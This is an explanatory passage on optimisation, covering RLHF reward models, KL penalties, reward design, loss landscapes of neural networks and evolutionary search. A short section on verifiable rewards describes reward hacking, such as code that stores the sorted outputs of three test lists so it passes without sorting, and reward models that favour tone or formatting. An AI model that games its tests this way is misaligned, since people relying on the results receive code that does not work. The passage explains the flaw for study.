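The theorem guarantees that the best policy under the original reward stays the best, so any error in specifying that reward remains. It doesn't guarantee that the search finds that policy, and a poorly chosen potential can slow learning. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the highest expected return obtainable from each state. This would make learning easy, but a designer who knew it would have little need to train the agent. A rough estimate is often available, though. For a grid in which a move succeeds 80% of the time,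 Ng and colleagues used minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential.

### Rewards for language models

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. In the simplest case, the model receives one reward after it completes the response. Nobody has a formula for how good an essay or a piece of advice is, so developers often learn the reward from human judgements, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they will prefer.

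The usual formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives responses $a$ and $b$ to the prompt $x$ the scores $r(x,a)$ and $r(x,b)$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,a) - r(x,b)]}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% probability, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% probability. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the log loss on the recorded choices. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes nothing.

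The formula converts agreement among people into reward. If 99% of people find one response very slightly better than another, the fitted difference in reward is $\log 99$, or about 4.6. If 60% think that one response is far better and 40% disagree, the difference is only about 0.4. A trivial improvement that nearly everyone notices therefore earns more reward than an important one that people dispute. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes a related problem. A reward model compresses many context-dependent values into one score, and features that often accompanied approval in the comparisons, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting, can earn reward on their own.

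Training usually combines the reward with a KL penalty, which charges the policy $\pi$ for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, E_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

$$\text{where}\quad D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

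The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The constant $\beta$ sets the price. For each prompt, the objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Suppose there are two possible responses, and the reference policy gives the first 90% of the time and the second 10%, but the second has a reward that is higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives the second response 23% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ it does so more than 99.9% of the time. Whether the penalty can contain the harm from a faulty reward is a matter for a later section.

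Some tasks allow an automatic check instead of a reward model. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run generated code on unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the right output for particular inputs. Rewards from such checks are called verifiable rewards. They don't depend on anyone's taste, but they cover only what the check measures. If the tests for a sorting function use three lists, code that stores the sorted versions of those lists passes without sorting anything. As Wang and colleagues point out, a check on the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation. Verifiable rewards are also often sparse, since a program that fails one test out of fifty may score the same as an empty file.

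### Fitness functions

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, often encoded as strings of numbers. In each round it scores them with the fitness function, discards the worst and produces new ones by altering and recombining the best. Because the algorithm compares scores and doesn't need a slope, the fitness function can be almost anything a computer can evaluate, including the error rate, which gradient descent can't minimize directly. Some versions need only a judgment of which of two candidates is better. But a run may need many thousands of evaluations. When each one requires a long simulation, engineers often substitute a quick approximation, which adds another proxy between the search and the true goal.

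The designer of a reward or fitness function usually starts with a raw score, such as the strength of a bridge design scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each constraint, the designer can multiply that score by a penalty factor, which is 1 if the candidate meets the constraint and smaller if it does not. Suppose a design that exceeds the weight limit has a raw score of 0.8 and one within the limit has 0.5. A penalty factor of 0.9 leaves the overweight design ahead at 0.72, while a factor of 0.5 puts it behind at 0.40. A factor of 0 for every violation would rule out illegal designs, but a design one kilogram over the limit would then score the same as one ten tonnes over, and the scores would not guide the search back to legal designs.

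A weighted sum can combine several objectives, but it can also exclude some reasonable compromises, as with the hospital's classifiers. Evolutionary algorithms keep many candidates at once, so they can instead spread the population along the Pareto front and leave the final choice to a person. This works best with two or three objectives. With more, the front becomes hard to display and the effort of covering it grows exponentially.

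Designers also add auxiliary objectives that guide the search, much like shaping rewards. For example, suppose a rush order in a factory schedule finishes late. Scheduling one of its early stages sooner is a necessary step towards finishing on time, but it leaves the completion time unchanged, so a fitness function based on completion time does not reward it. Adding a term for the delay of each stage rewards this step. The theorem of Ng and colleagues does not apply to such terms. The extra rewards it covers cancel along the agent's path, whereas an auxiliary term stays in the score of the finished schedule and can change which schedule is best.

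### How people write rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards that researchers were using to train self-driving cars. The theory of safe shaping was by then over twenty years old. They devised eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 publications, including every paper on the subject they had found at a leading robotics or machine learning venue. They found flaws in nearly all the rewards.

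One check is whether the reward unintentionally encourages unwanted behaviour, which arithmetic can reveal in simple cases. If a car earns 1 for each kilometre and loses 50 for a crash, a car that crashes after 60 kilometres has a higher return than one that stays parked. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that such faults are much harder to find by hand in a realistic driving simulator. However, it found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards and called for an automatic one.

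*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studies how flaws in reward functions arise. Experts usually write a dense reward, train an agent on it, and adjust the numbers until the agent performs well. In a controlled study that imitated this routine, experts overfitted their rewards to the learning algorithm they were using. Such a reward may fail when someone trains a different algorithm on it. In effect, the expert has changed the objective to correct for one algorithm's optimisation error, and an algorithm with other weaknesses needs a different correction.

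The experts also tended to set rewards in proportion to how good they judged each action to be in each state, although the agent maximises the sum of the rewards. For the robot that has to deliver a mug, a designer may feel that setting the mug down in the right place is ten times as good as holding it steady, and so may give 10 for the first and 1 per step for the second. Without discounting, a robot that holds the mug for eleven steps collects more reward than it would get for the delivery, and its best policy is to keep holding it. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle reward had the same defect.

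### Rewards written by language models

Trial and error of this kind is easy to automate. Eureka, a system that researchers at Nvidia and several universities published in 2023, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, to write the rewards. GPT-4 read the code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, then wrote several candidate rewards as computer programs. Eureka trained an agent on each one, measured how well the agents did, and sent GPT-4 the best program along with statistics on how the value of each part of its reward had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote improved versions, and the cycle repeated. On 29 simulated tasks, mostly in robotics, the resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts in 83% of cases.

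Eureka is an evolutionary search whose candidates are rewards. Its fitness function is the measure of task success, which people still had to write. Its results therefore show that a language model can be better than experts at turning a known measure of success into a reward that an agent can learn from, but not that it can work out what the measure should be. Because the search resembles the routine that Booth and colleagues studied, its rewards could also overfit to the learning algorithm in the same way.

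Developers now also use language models instead of people to judge responses. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judging model compares or grades responses, sometimes against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. This is much cheaper than human comparison and can be used for tasks that no unit test covers. But Wang and colleagues argue that the reward then approximates another model's estimate of human values, including that model's blind spots and its bias toward certain kinds of wording. Even when a person writes "be accurate" in a rubric, the judging model still determines which answers count as accurate, and the policy is trained on those judgments.

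## Where gradient descent stops in neural networks

Even with a suitable objective, gradient descent may not reach a good score. When a neural network's loss stops falling, people often say the search is stuck in a local minimum, like the run that ended in the right-hand valley of the quartic. Researchers have proved that some small networks have bad local minima and have counted how often training ends in them. In large networks, the evidence suggests that saddle points and long, nearly flat slopes are more likely causes, but nobody has ruled out bad local minima.

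### From local minima to saddle points

Researchers long expected gradient descent to end in one of a huge number of poor local minima. According to Kawaguchi's *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016), worries about non-convex training were a major reason convex methods displaced neural networks for a time.

*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) argues that saddle points are a greater obstacle than local minima. At a point with zero gradient, the loss can curve up or down along each of $N$ perpendicular directions, where $N$ is the number of parameters. At a local minimum, it can't curve down along any of them. If each direction were an independent coin flip, the chance that all of them curve up would be $2^{-N}$, about one in a thousand for 10 parameters and one in $10^{30}$ for 100.

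In real loss functions, the curvatures in different directions depend on one another, and the chance that a direction curves downward varies with the loss. Dauphin and colleagues drew on a 2007 result by Bray and Dean about random functions of many variables. At zero-gradient points of such functions, a larger share of directions curve downward when the loss is higher. Zero-gradient points far above the global minimum are therefore almost all saddles, and almost all local minima have a loss close to that of the global minimum.

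To test whether this pattern holds for neural networks, Dauphin and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer on shrunken images. They located zero-gradient points with Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as slope and converges to saddles as readily as to minima. As predicted, the share of downward directions at these points rose with the loss. The loss was also almost flat in many directions around them, so a training run that passes near a saddle can slow so much that it seems to have reached a local minimum. This is suggestive evidence at best for larger networks, because the match with the theory was only qualitative and the test covered only the points that Newton's method found.

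### Why noise helps a search leave a saddle

The loss $5x^2 - y^2$ has a saddle point at the origin. With a step size of 0.05, each step of gradient descent halves $x$ and multiplies $y$ by 1.1. If $y$ starts at 0.000001, it takes 145 steps to reach 1, and the loss barely changes for most of that time. A random nudge that moves $y$ to 0.01 reduces this to 49 steps. Noise helps because a random nudge almost always causes some displacement along the downhill direction, which gradient descent then amplifies, whereas in a valley later steps would cancel the nudge.

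Without noise, gradient descent almost always leaves such saddles eventually. But Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, proved that it can take exponentially long, even from an ordinary random start. Delays can multiply when the path leads to a second saddle. During the 145 steps above, $x$ shrinks by a factor of $2^{145}$. If $x$ is the downhill direction at the next saddle and grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, gradient descent needs over 1,000 further steps to bring $x$ back to its original size. A nudge at each saddle keeps the delays from building on one another.

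*How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017) studies an algorithm that adds small random nudges to gradient descent. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm gets close to a local minimum in as many steps as plain gradient descent needs to get close to any point with zero gradient. Most engineers already get some noise from stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples.

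### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several layers of weights, with no nonlinear function between layers. It can only represent linear functions, but its loss is non-convex in the weights. Suppose each layer has one weight and the output should equal the input. For two layers, with weights $a$ and $b$, the loss is $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$. It is zero at $a=b=1$ and at $a=b=-1$, but ½ at the midpoint, $a=b=0$.

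Kawaguchi proved that linear networks of any depth and width trained on squared error have no spurious local minima, under mild conditions on the data. Every zero-gradient point that is not a global minimum is a saddle. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) shows that there are also no spurious minima for any convex differentiable loss if the hidden layers are wide enough. Spurious minima can appear if the loss has kinks, as absolute error does.

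However, Kawaguchi also showed that networks with three or more layers of weights have saddles at which the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction. In the one-weight example with two layers, the loss near zero is about $\tfrac12 - ab$, which curves downwards along $a=b$. With three layers it is about $\tfrac12 - abc$, which has no curvature at zero and falls only as the cube of the distance. The table shows roughly how many steps equal weights take to grow to 0.5 at a step size of 0.05.

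| Starting weights | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 130 | 20,000 |

A small nudge is therefore much less useful at the three-layer saddle.

Kawaguchi extended the theorem to networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. The extension assumes that each unit is on or off at random, independently of the network's input and weights. In a real ReLU network, the input and weights determine which units are on, and this dependence makes the network non-linear. The extension therefore gives little evidence about whether real ReLU networks have spurious minima.

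### How small ReLU networks get trapped

Some of them do. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used a setting in which a fixed network, the teacher, produces the right answers and a second network, the student, learns to match them. With $M$ teacher units and $K$ student units, the outputs are

$$\text{teacher: } \sum_{m=1}^{M} \max(0, v_m \cdot x), \qquad \text{student: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0, w_k \cdot x).$$

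The inputs $x$ follow a normal distribution, and the loss is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, averaged over that distribution. A student with at least as many units as the teacher can match it exactly, so there is no approximation error. Training uses the population loss itself, so there is no estimation error either, and any loss that remains at the end is optimisation error.

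Safran and Shamir proved with computer assistance that spurious local minima exist when the student and teacher networks have the same number of units, from 6 to 20, and the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and of equal length. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so almost all teachers of these sizes lead to such minima. In their experiments, training often ended in a spurious minimum, and more often with larger networks.

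*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) describes the local minima that a student network can reach when trained to match a teacher network. The gradient depends on the weights only through the overlaps (dot products) between pairs of student units and between student and teacher units, so the researchers could follow training with a small set of exact equations instead of simulating a network with many inputs. They ran gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, from 10,000 random starts for each pair of student and teacher sizes. When the student and teacher had the same number of units, 98.8% of runs reached the global minimum at 6 units, 66.4% at 10, and 5.2% at 20.

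The failed runs ended at a few distinct levels of loss, and each level corresponds to a number of student units that point away from the teacher's directions. Suppose that a student unit should match a teacher unit with weights $v$ but has weights $-v$ instead. The resulting error is

$$\max(0, v\cdot x) - \max(0, -v\cdot x) = v \cdot x,$$

which is a linear function of the input. The other student units can supply part of this missing term by tilting slightly towards $v$. Once they have done so, the gradient is zero, and turning the reversed unit a little way back raises the loss because the other units have adjusted to its error. A larger student has more units to share the adjustment, which may be one reason why larger students got trapped more often.

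When Huang and colleagues gave student networks at these minima small random nudges, gradient descent brought them back. The noise in stochastic gradient descent doesn't help them escape either when the steps are small enough and the inputs have many dimensions, because the algorithm then follows the same path as gradient flow.

Forcing the student's weight vectors to stay perpendicular and of fixed length prevents the adjustment and removes this kind of minimum. But with 17 units, students trained under that constraint still had high losses after 20 million steps. Huang and colleagues suggest that successful students pass through stages in which their units overlap. The constraint prevents this overlap, so removing known local minima may also block paths to the solution.

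### One or two extra units

The most reassuring experiments use overparameterised students. Huang and colleagues trained students of 17, 18 and 19 units to match a teacher of 17 units. The table shows the share of runs that ended with each number of reversed units, where zero reversed units means the run reached the global minimum.

| Reversed units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
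|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

An extra unit can turn a local minimum into a saddle. Replacing one unit with two copies that each contribute half its output leaves the network's function and loss unchanged. But the copies can now move in opposite directions, and Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) proved in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* that for some minima this movement lowers the loss. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) shows that adding one or two units removes certain symmetric families of spurious minima.

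Adding units to the student does not make the problem convex or remove all the local minima where gradient descent can get stuck. In the setting that Safran and colleagues studied, the loss is strongly convex near the global minimum when student and teacher have the same size, but it is not even locally convex there if the student has any extra units. Huang and colleagues found that minima with two or more reversed units remain when the student has one extra unit, in forms that don't exist in the smaller student.

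The paper's numbers are also less consistent than the table suggests. The paper says that nearly all runs reach the global minimum with one extra unit, but its tables give between 57.5% and 64.2%. For 19 student units, another table gives 77.5% instead of 99.6%, without explanation. When the student also learned the weight on each unit's output, the share was 99.5%.

More importantly, a single extra unit helps less as the teacher grows:

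| Teacher units | Success with equal sizes | Success with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.1% | 99.7% |
| 12 | 45.1% | 91.4% |
| 15 | 21.8% | 75.4% |
| 19 | 7.4% | 44.2% |

If this trend continues, a teacher with thousands of units would need many more than one or two extra student units, but these experiments cannot show how many.

### A minimum that extra width cannot remove

For some teachers, adding units to the student never removes all spurious local minima. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) construct a teacher with three units and two inputs for which students of every width from three upwards have a spurious local minimum. Their theorem proves that these minima exist, but not how often a random start leads to one, so training could still succeed nearly always.

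Changing the architecture does remove this trap. A linear skip connection adds a learned term $b \cdot x$ that goes straight from the input to the output. (The residual connections in most modern networks are a relative of this, since they carry a layer's input past the layer.) The remedy works because

$$\max(0, z) = \tfrac12 |z| + \tfrac12 z.$$

The first part is the same for units with weights $w$ and $-w$, and the skip connection can absorb the second part. The skip connection can therefore correct any error caused by a unit that points exactly the wrong way.

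Zimmermann and colleagues prove that no spurious minima remain if both networks have a skip connection, the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the teacher has positive output weights and weight vectors that all lie in one plane, and the student's output weights are non-negative. Language models generated the proofs, which were formalised in Lean, a proof-checking program. The theorem doesn't cover Huang and colleagues' teacher, whose 17 weight vectors are mutually perpendicular and so can't all lie in one plane.

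### Traps that finite data create

The teacher-student results above concern the population loss instead of the training loss. When the loss is smooth, this often makes little difference, because with enough data the slopes and curvatures of the training loss approach those of the population loss. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (Wang, Díaz and Jiang, 2026) shows that this reasoning can fail if the loss has kinks.

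Their example is robust phase retrieval, a problem from physics and signal processing. The task is to recover an unknown vector $x^*$, up to its sign, from measurements that give the square of $a_i \cdot x^*$ for known random vectors $a_i$. The loss is the average absolute difference between the measured squares and those that a candidate $x$ would produce:

$$F_n(x) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \left| (a_i \cdot x)^2 - (a_i \cdot x^*)^2 \right|.$$

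The population loss has no spurious local minima. But for any fixed dimension $d \geq 4$, the probability that the training loss has one stays above 0.136 as the number of measurements $n$ grows without limit. The expected number of spurious minima grows at least in proportion to $n^{d/2-1}$.

A one-parameter function from the same paper shows how this can happen. Let the loss be $-t^2 + c|t|$, where $c$ is the average of $n$ random numbers from a standard normal distribution. With infinite data, $c$ is zero and $t=0$ is the top of a hill. With finite data, $c$ is positive half the time, however large $n$ is. When $c$ is positive, $c|t|$ is larger than $t^2$ close to zero, which puts a sharp dip at the top of the hill.

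The dip shrinks as the amount of data grows. With $n = 10{,}000$, a typical positive $c$ is 0.01, which makes the dip 0.005 wide on each side and 0.000025 deep. A search with ordinary steps would probably jump over it, so we can infer little about training from the existence of a spurious minimum unless its basin is large. Zimmermann and colleagues avoid this problem when they extend their theorem to finite data, because they consider only students that score at least as well as every other student within a chosen distance.

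Phase retrieval is not a neural network, and other researchers have shown that a slightly smoothed version of its loss has no such traps. But the training loss of a ReLU network also has kinks, so proofs about the network's population loss don't automatically apply to its training loss.

### Slopes that never end

A search can also stall where there is no minimum nearby. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found channels along which the loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, while some weights grow towards infinity. In such a channel, two units with smooth response $\sigma$ become nearly identical, but their outputs receive large weights of opposite sign. In the simplest case they jointly compute

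$$\frac{\sigma(z+\epsilon) - \sigma(z-\epsilon)}{2\epsilon},$$

which approaches the slope $\sigma'(z)$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The pair then computes a function that neither unit could compute alone. The remaining improvement in the loss is proportional to $\epsilon^2$, so each doubling of the output weights cuts it to a quarter.

Gradient descent can't follow a channel far, because the sides get steeper as the floor gets flatter. At a point where the loss has curvature $\lambda$ in some direction, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the displacement in that direction by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last. On the quartic, gradient descent with a step size of 0.13 could settle in the right-hand valley but not at the global minimum, where the curve bends more sharply. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent*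 (2022) examines how a neural network's loss can rise at some steps but still fall over the long run when the curvature is above $2/\eta$. In a channel, training stalls near the point where the curvature reaches $2/\eta$, and the result looks like an ordinary flat minimum.

Martinelli and colleagues trained small networks from standard random starts and found that a substantial share ended in channels on every dataset they tried. These runs reached losses similar to runs that ended at ordinary minima, so a channel is not necessarily a bad place to stop. In one toy example, the lowest possible loss lies at the end of a channel, so no finite weights reach it. How often large models enter channels is still unknown.

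Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, questioned whether training ends at a point. He tracked the weights of networks whose loss seemed to have converged and found that the weights were still moving long distances through flat regions.

### What is known about large networks

Experiments on larger networks also suggest connected flat regions instead of separate valleys. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes mode connectivity, the discovery that continuous paths of near-zero loss join solutions from different training runs. It also cites a proof by Nguyen that in sufficiently overparameterised deep networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs, all the weight settings with training loss at or below any chosen level form one connected region. From any starting point, some path therefore leads to as low a loss as the network can reach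 and never rises above the starting loss, so such a network can't have a hump like the one that separates the quartic's valleys.

This theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds the path. Gradient descent follows the local slope, which can be almost zero over long distances. For some tasks, such as parity, the slope contains almost no information about where the solution lies. Proofs of this kind also usually require a layer with at least as many units as there are training examples. Language models are far from meeting that condition, because their layers have thousands of units and they train on trillions of tokens.

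The teacher-student experiments can't tell us whether language models reach a global minimum, because nobody knows how large a "teacher" for human language would be. A model with a trillion parameters might be overparameterised for that task or much too small. Mode connectivity doesn't answer the question either. Different runs reach similarly good solutions with no barrier between them, but they could all fall short of the global minimum by the same amount.

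Large image classifiers often reach almost zero training loss, and since the loss can't go below zero, those runs can't be stuck at a bad local minimum. However, a language model's cross-entropy can't reach zero on a large and varied body of text, because the text is partly unpredictable. Nobody knows the lowest loss that a given model could reach, so nobody can tell from the final loss alone how much of it is optimisation error.

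## Why evolutionary search gets stuck

An evolutionary algorithm doesn't follow a slope, so a single random change can move a candidate out of a local optimum that would trap gradient descent. But when several parts of a candidate have to change together, the right combination can take a very long time to appear.

A typical algorithm starts with a population of random candidates and repeats five steps:

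1. Compute the fitness of every candidate.
2. Select parents, favouring those with high fitness.
3. Recombine the parents, so that each child gets some parts from one and some from the other (crossover).
4. Mutate the children by making small random changes.
5. Replace some or all of the old candidates, usually the worst, with the children.

Many versions of evolutionary search always keep the best candidate found so far, so the best score never falls. If mutation can turn any candidate into any other, these versions eventually reach the global optimum, but this may take too long to be practical.

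### Three bits at once

Suppose that each candidate is a string of 20 bits. The algorithm keeps one parent and produces one child per generation, flipping each bit with probability 1/20. The child replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. If the only remaining improvement requires flipping three particular bits and leaving the other 17 alone, the chance of producing it in any one generation is

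$$\left(\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^3 \left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^{17} \approx 0.000052,$$

and the expected wait is about 19,000 generations. If each of the three flips raised the score by itself, the algorithm would need only about 100.

The Jump function is the standard test for this situation. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) describes it as the most intensively studied benchmark with local optima in the theory of randomised search. For a string of $n$ bits, of which $m$ are ones, and a gap of size $k$,

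$$\text{Jump}(m) = \begin{cases} m + k & \text{if } m \le n-k \text{ or } m = n, \\ n - m & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $n = 20$ and $k = 3$, the top of the scale looks like this:

| Ones in the string | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 18 | 19 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 23 |

Every string with 17 ones is a local optimum. A string with 19 ones is closer to the best solution but has the worst score in the table, and removing ones from it raises the score. Problems like this, in which improving the score leads away from the best solution, are called deceptive.

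*Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) gives the chance of crossing the gap in one generation as $(1-1/n)^{n-k}\,n^{-k}$, so the expected wait is more than $n^k$ generations. For a gap of three in a string of 100 bits, the wait is about 2.7 million generations. For a gap of five in a string of 20 bits, it is about 6.9 million, and guessing at random would be faster because only about a million 20-bit strings exist.

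A higher mutation rate helps if the designer knows the size of the gap. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (2017) proves that the best fixed rate for this algorithm is about $k/n$. In the 20-bit example, a rate of 3/20 cuts the expected wait from 19,000 generations to about 4,700. However, the expected wait to flip one particular bit and no others rises from 53 generations to 146, and the slowdown from choosing the wrong rate grows exponentially with $k$. Another option is a mutation operator that usually flips a few bits and occasionally flips many. For a fixed gap, the wait still grows at least as fast as $n^k$.

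### How selection removes diversity

Recombination can cross the gap much faster if the population is diverse. Suppose two parents each have 17 ones, but the first has its zeros in positions 1 to 3 and the second in positions 4 to 6. If a child takes each bit from either parent at random, it has 20 ones with probability $(1/2)^6$, or 1 in 64.

Selection tends to destroy this diversity before the search can use it. Suppose one candidate in a population of 100 scores higher than the rest. If each generation keeps the best 50 and copies each once, the copies of the leader double every generation and fill the population after seven. All parents then have their zeros in the same positions, so recombining them returns the same string. This is called premature convergence, and it leaves the search dependent on rare mutations. Candidates that score as well as the leader can also disappear, because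 survival among equals depends partly on chance.

Engineers can slow this process by splitting the population into islands that exchange candidates only occasionally, or by making similar candidates compete mainly with one another. Both methods also slow the spread of real improvements.

Some algorithms create the variation they need from a single parent. The $(1+(\lambda,\lambda))$ genetic algorithm produces several heavily mutated children, then crosses the best of them with the parent, which can undo harmful mutations while keeping useful ones. According to *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (2026), this algorithm can solve Jump in time that grows roughly as $n^{(k+1)/2}$, while many classic mutation-based algorithms need $n^k$. For a gap of three, that means $n^2$ instead of $n^3$. But the best settings for Jump are very different from those for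 simple problems, so the designer again has to know something about the gap.

### Searching for novelty in a maze

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested evolutionary search on a deceptive maze problem. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot to a goal, using sensors for nearby walls and for the goal's direction. In one search, a network's fitness was a constant minus the robot's straight-line distance from the goal when time ran out. In the harder of two mazes, some dead ends were close to the goal, while the real route passed through places with much lower fitness.

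A second method, novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded robots for ending up where few had ended up before. The score of a network $x$ was its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours,

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where the neighbours $\mu_i$ came from the current population and an archive of earlier candidates that had been unusual when they appeared. The distance between two networks was the squared distance between their robots' final positions. Lehman and Stanley used the goal only to decide when to stop. They also ran a version that selected parents at random, and later repeated the comparison of fitness and novelty with two outer walls of the hard maze removed. The table shows how many runs reached the goal.

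| Basis of selection | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze without two walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

On the hard maze, selecting by distance to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. On the medium maze, novelty search and distance-based search both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and distance-based search needed about 56,000.

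The same pattern appeared when Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a two-legged robot. Rewarding distance travelled favours a robot that falls far forward over one that swings its legs in a promising rhythm but topples sooner. Across 50 runs of each method, robots evolved by novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average and 13.7 metres at best, compared with 2.88 and 6.8 metres for the objective-based search.

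Lehman and Stanley conclude that pursuing an objective can prevent a search from reaching it, because the objective may not reward the intermediate steps. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that an objective's gradient becomes less informative as the objective becomes more ambitious.

However, novelty search depends on a well-chosen description of behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search could not distinguish a dead end from a corridor elsewhere that was equally far from the goal, and only 11 of 40 runs solved the hard maze. A second weakness appeared in the runs without outer walls, where a robot that left the maze could keep reaching new positions by driving off in slightly different directions, without learning anything about mazes.

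However, lengthening the description by recording the robot's position 200 times per run instead of once made no significant difference. Lehman and Stanley suggest that this was because their algorithm starts with small networks, which can produce only simple behaviour, and adds complexity gradually. The size of the description therefore seems to matter less than how easily the search can produce useless novelty.

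A different objective might have worked in the maze. The distance-based score is highest only when the robot is at the goal, so it identifies the right solution, and its failure is an optimisation error. Measuring distance along the corridors instead of through the walls would keep the same global optimum and remove the reward for entering dead ends, but a designer needs to know the route to compute that distance. Novelty search required less knowledge of the task, but Lehman and Stanley still used some when they described behaviour by the robot's final position, because the task is to reach a position.

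### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, combines the search for variety with a fitness function. The designer divides the possible behaviours into cells, for instance by laying a 10-by-10 grid over the maze, and the algorithm keeps the fittest candidate found in each cell. In each round it picks an occupied cell at random, mutates the occupant and works out which cell the child belongs in. The child takes that cell if it is empty or its occupant scores lower. A robot in a dead end near the goal can't displace one halfway along the real route, because they are in different cells.

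The designer still has to choose what to measure, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of measurements. With ten divisions per measurement, two measurements give 100 cells and six give a million. But a coarse grid may be enough. When Lehman and Stanley rounded final positions to a four-by-four grid, novelty search still solved the hard maze, but took about three times as many evaluations. No method of this kind is best for every problem. The no-free-lunch theorems, covered later, make this precise.

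### Language models that propose mutations

In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, the candidates are computer programs and a language model proposes the mutations. The user supplies a starting program, a problem description and an evaluator, a program that computes fitness. The system gives the language model some of the better programs, collects its modified versions, scores them and keeps the best. It preserves diversity with techniques such as islands or MAP-Elites, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

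A random mutation rarely makes three useful changes at once, but a language model can rewrite a whole function in one step. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that searching over programs may also avoid many poor local optima in mathematics, because these are messy objects that no simple program generates. In most of the paper's experiments, each program was itself a search method that had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far.

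Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of 67 mathematical problems and matched it on 36. It fell short on the remaining eight.

AlphaEvolve still gets stuck, as it did when asked to find a small set of points with a certain geometric property in a finite plane of $q^2$ points. Without hints, the search found sets that left out on the order of $q \log q$ points. Georgiev and colleagues then repeated the experiment and mentioned that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points, far more for large $q$, was possible. The search immediately found sets that left out about that many, so the first run had stopped well short of what the system could find.

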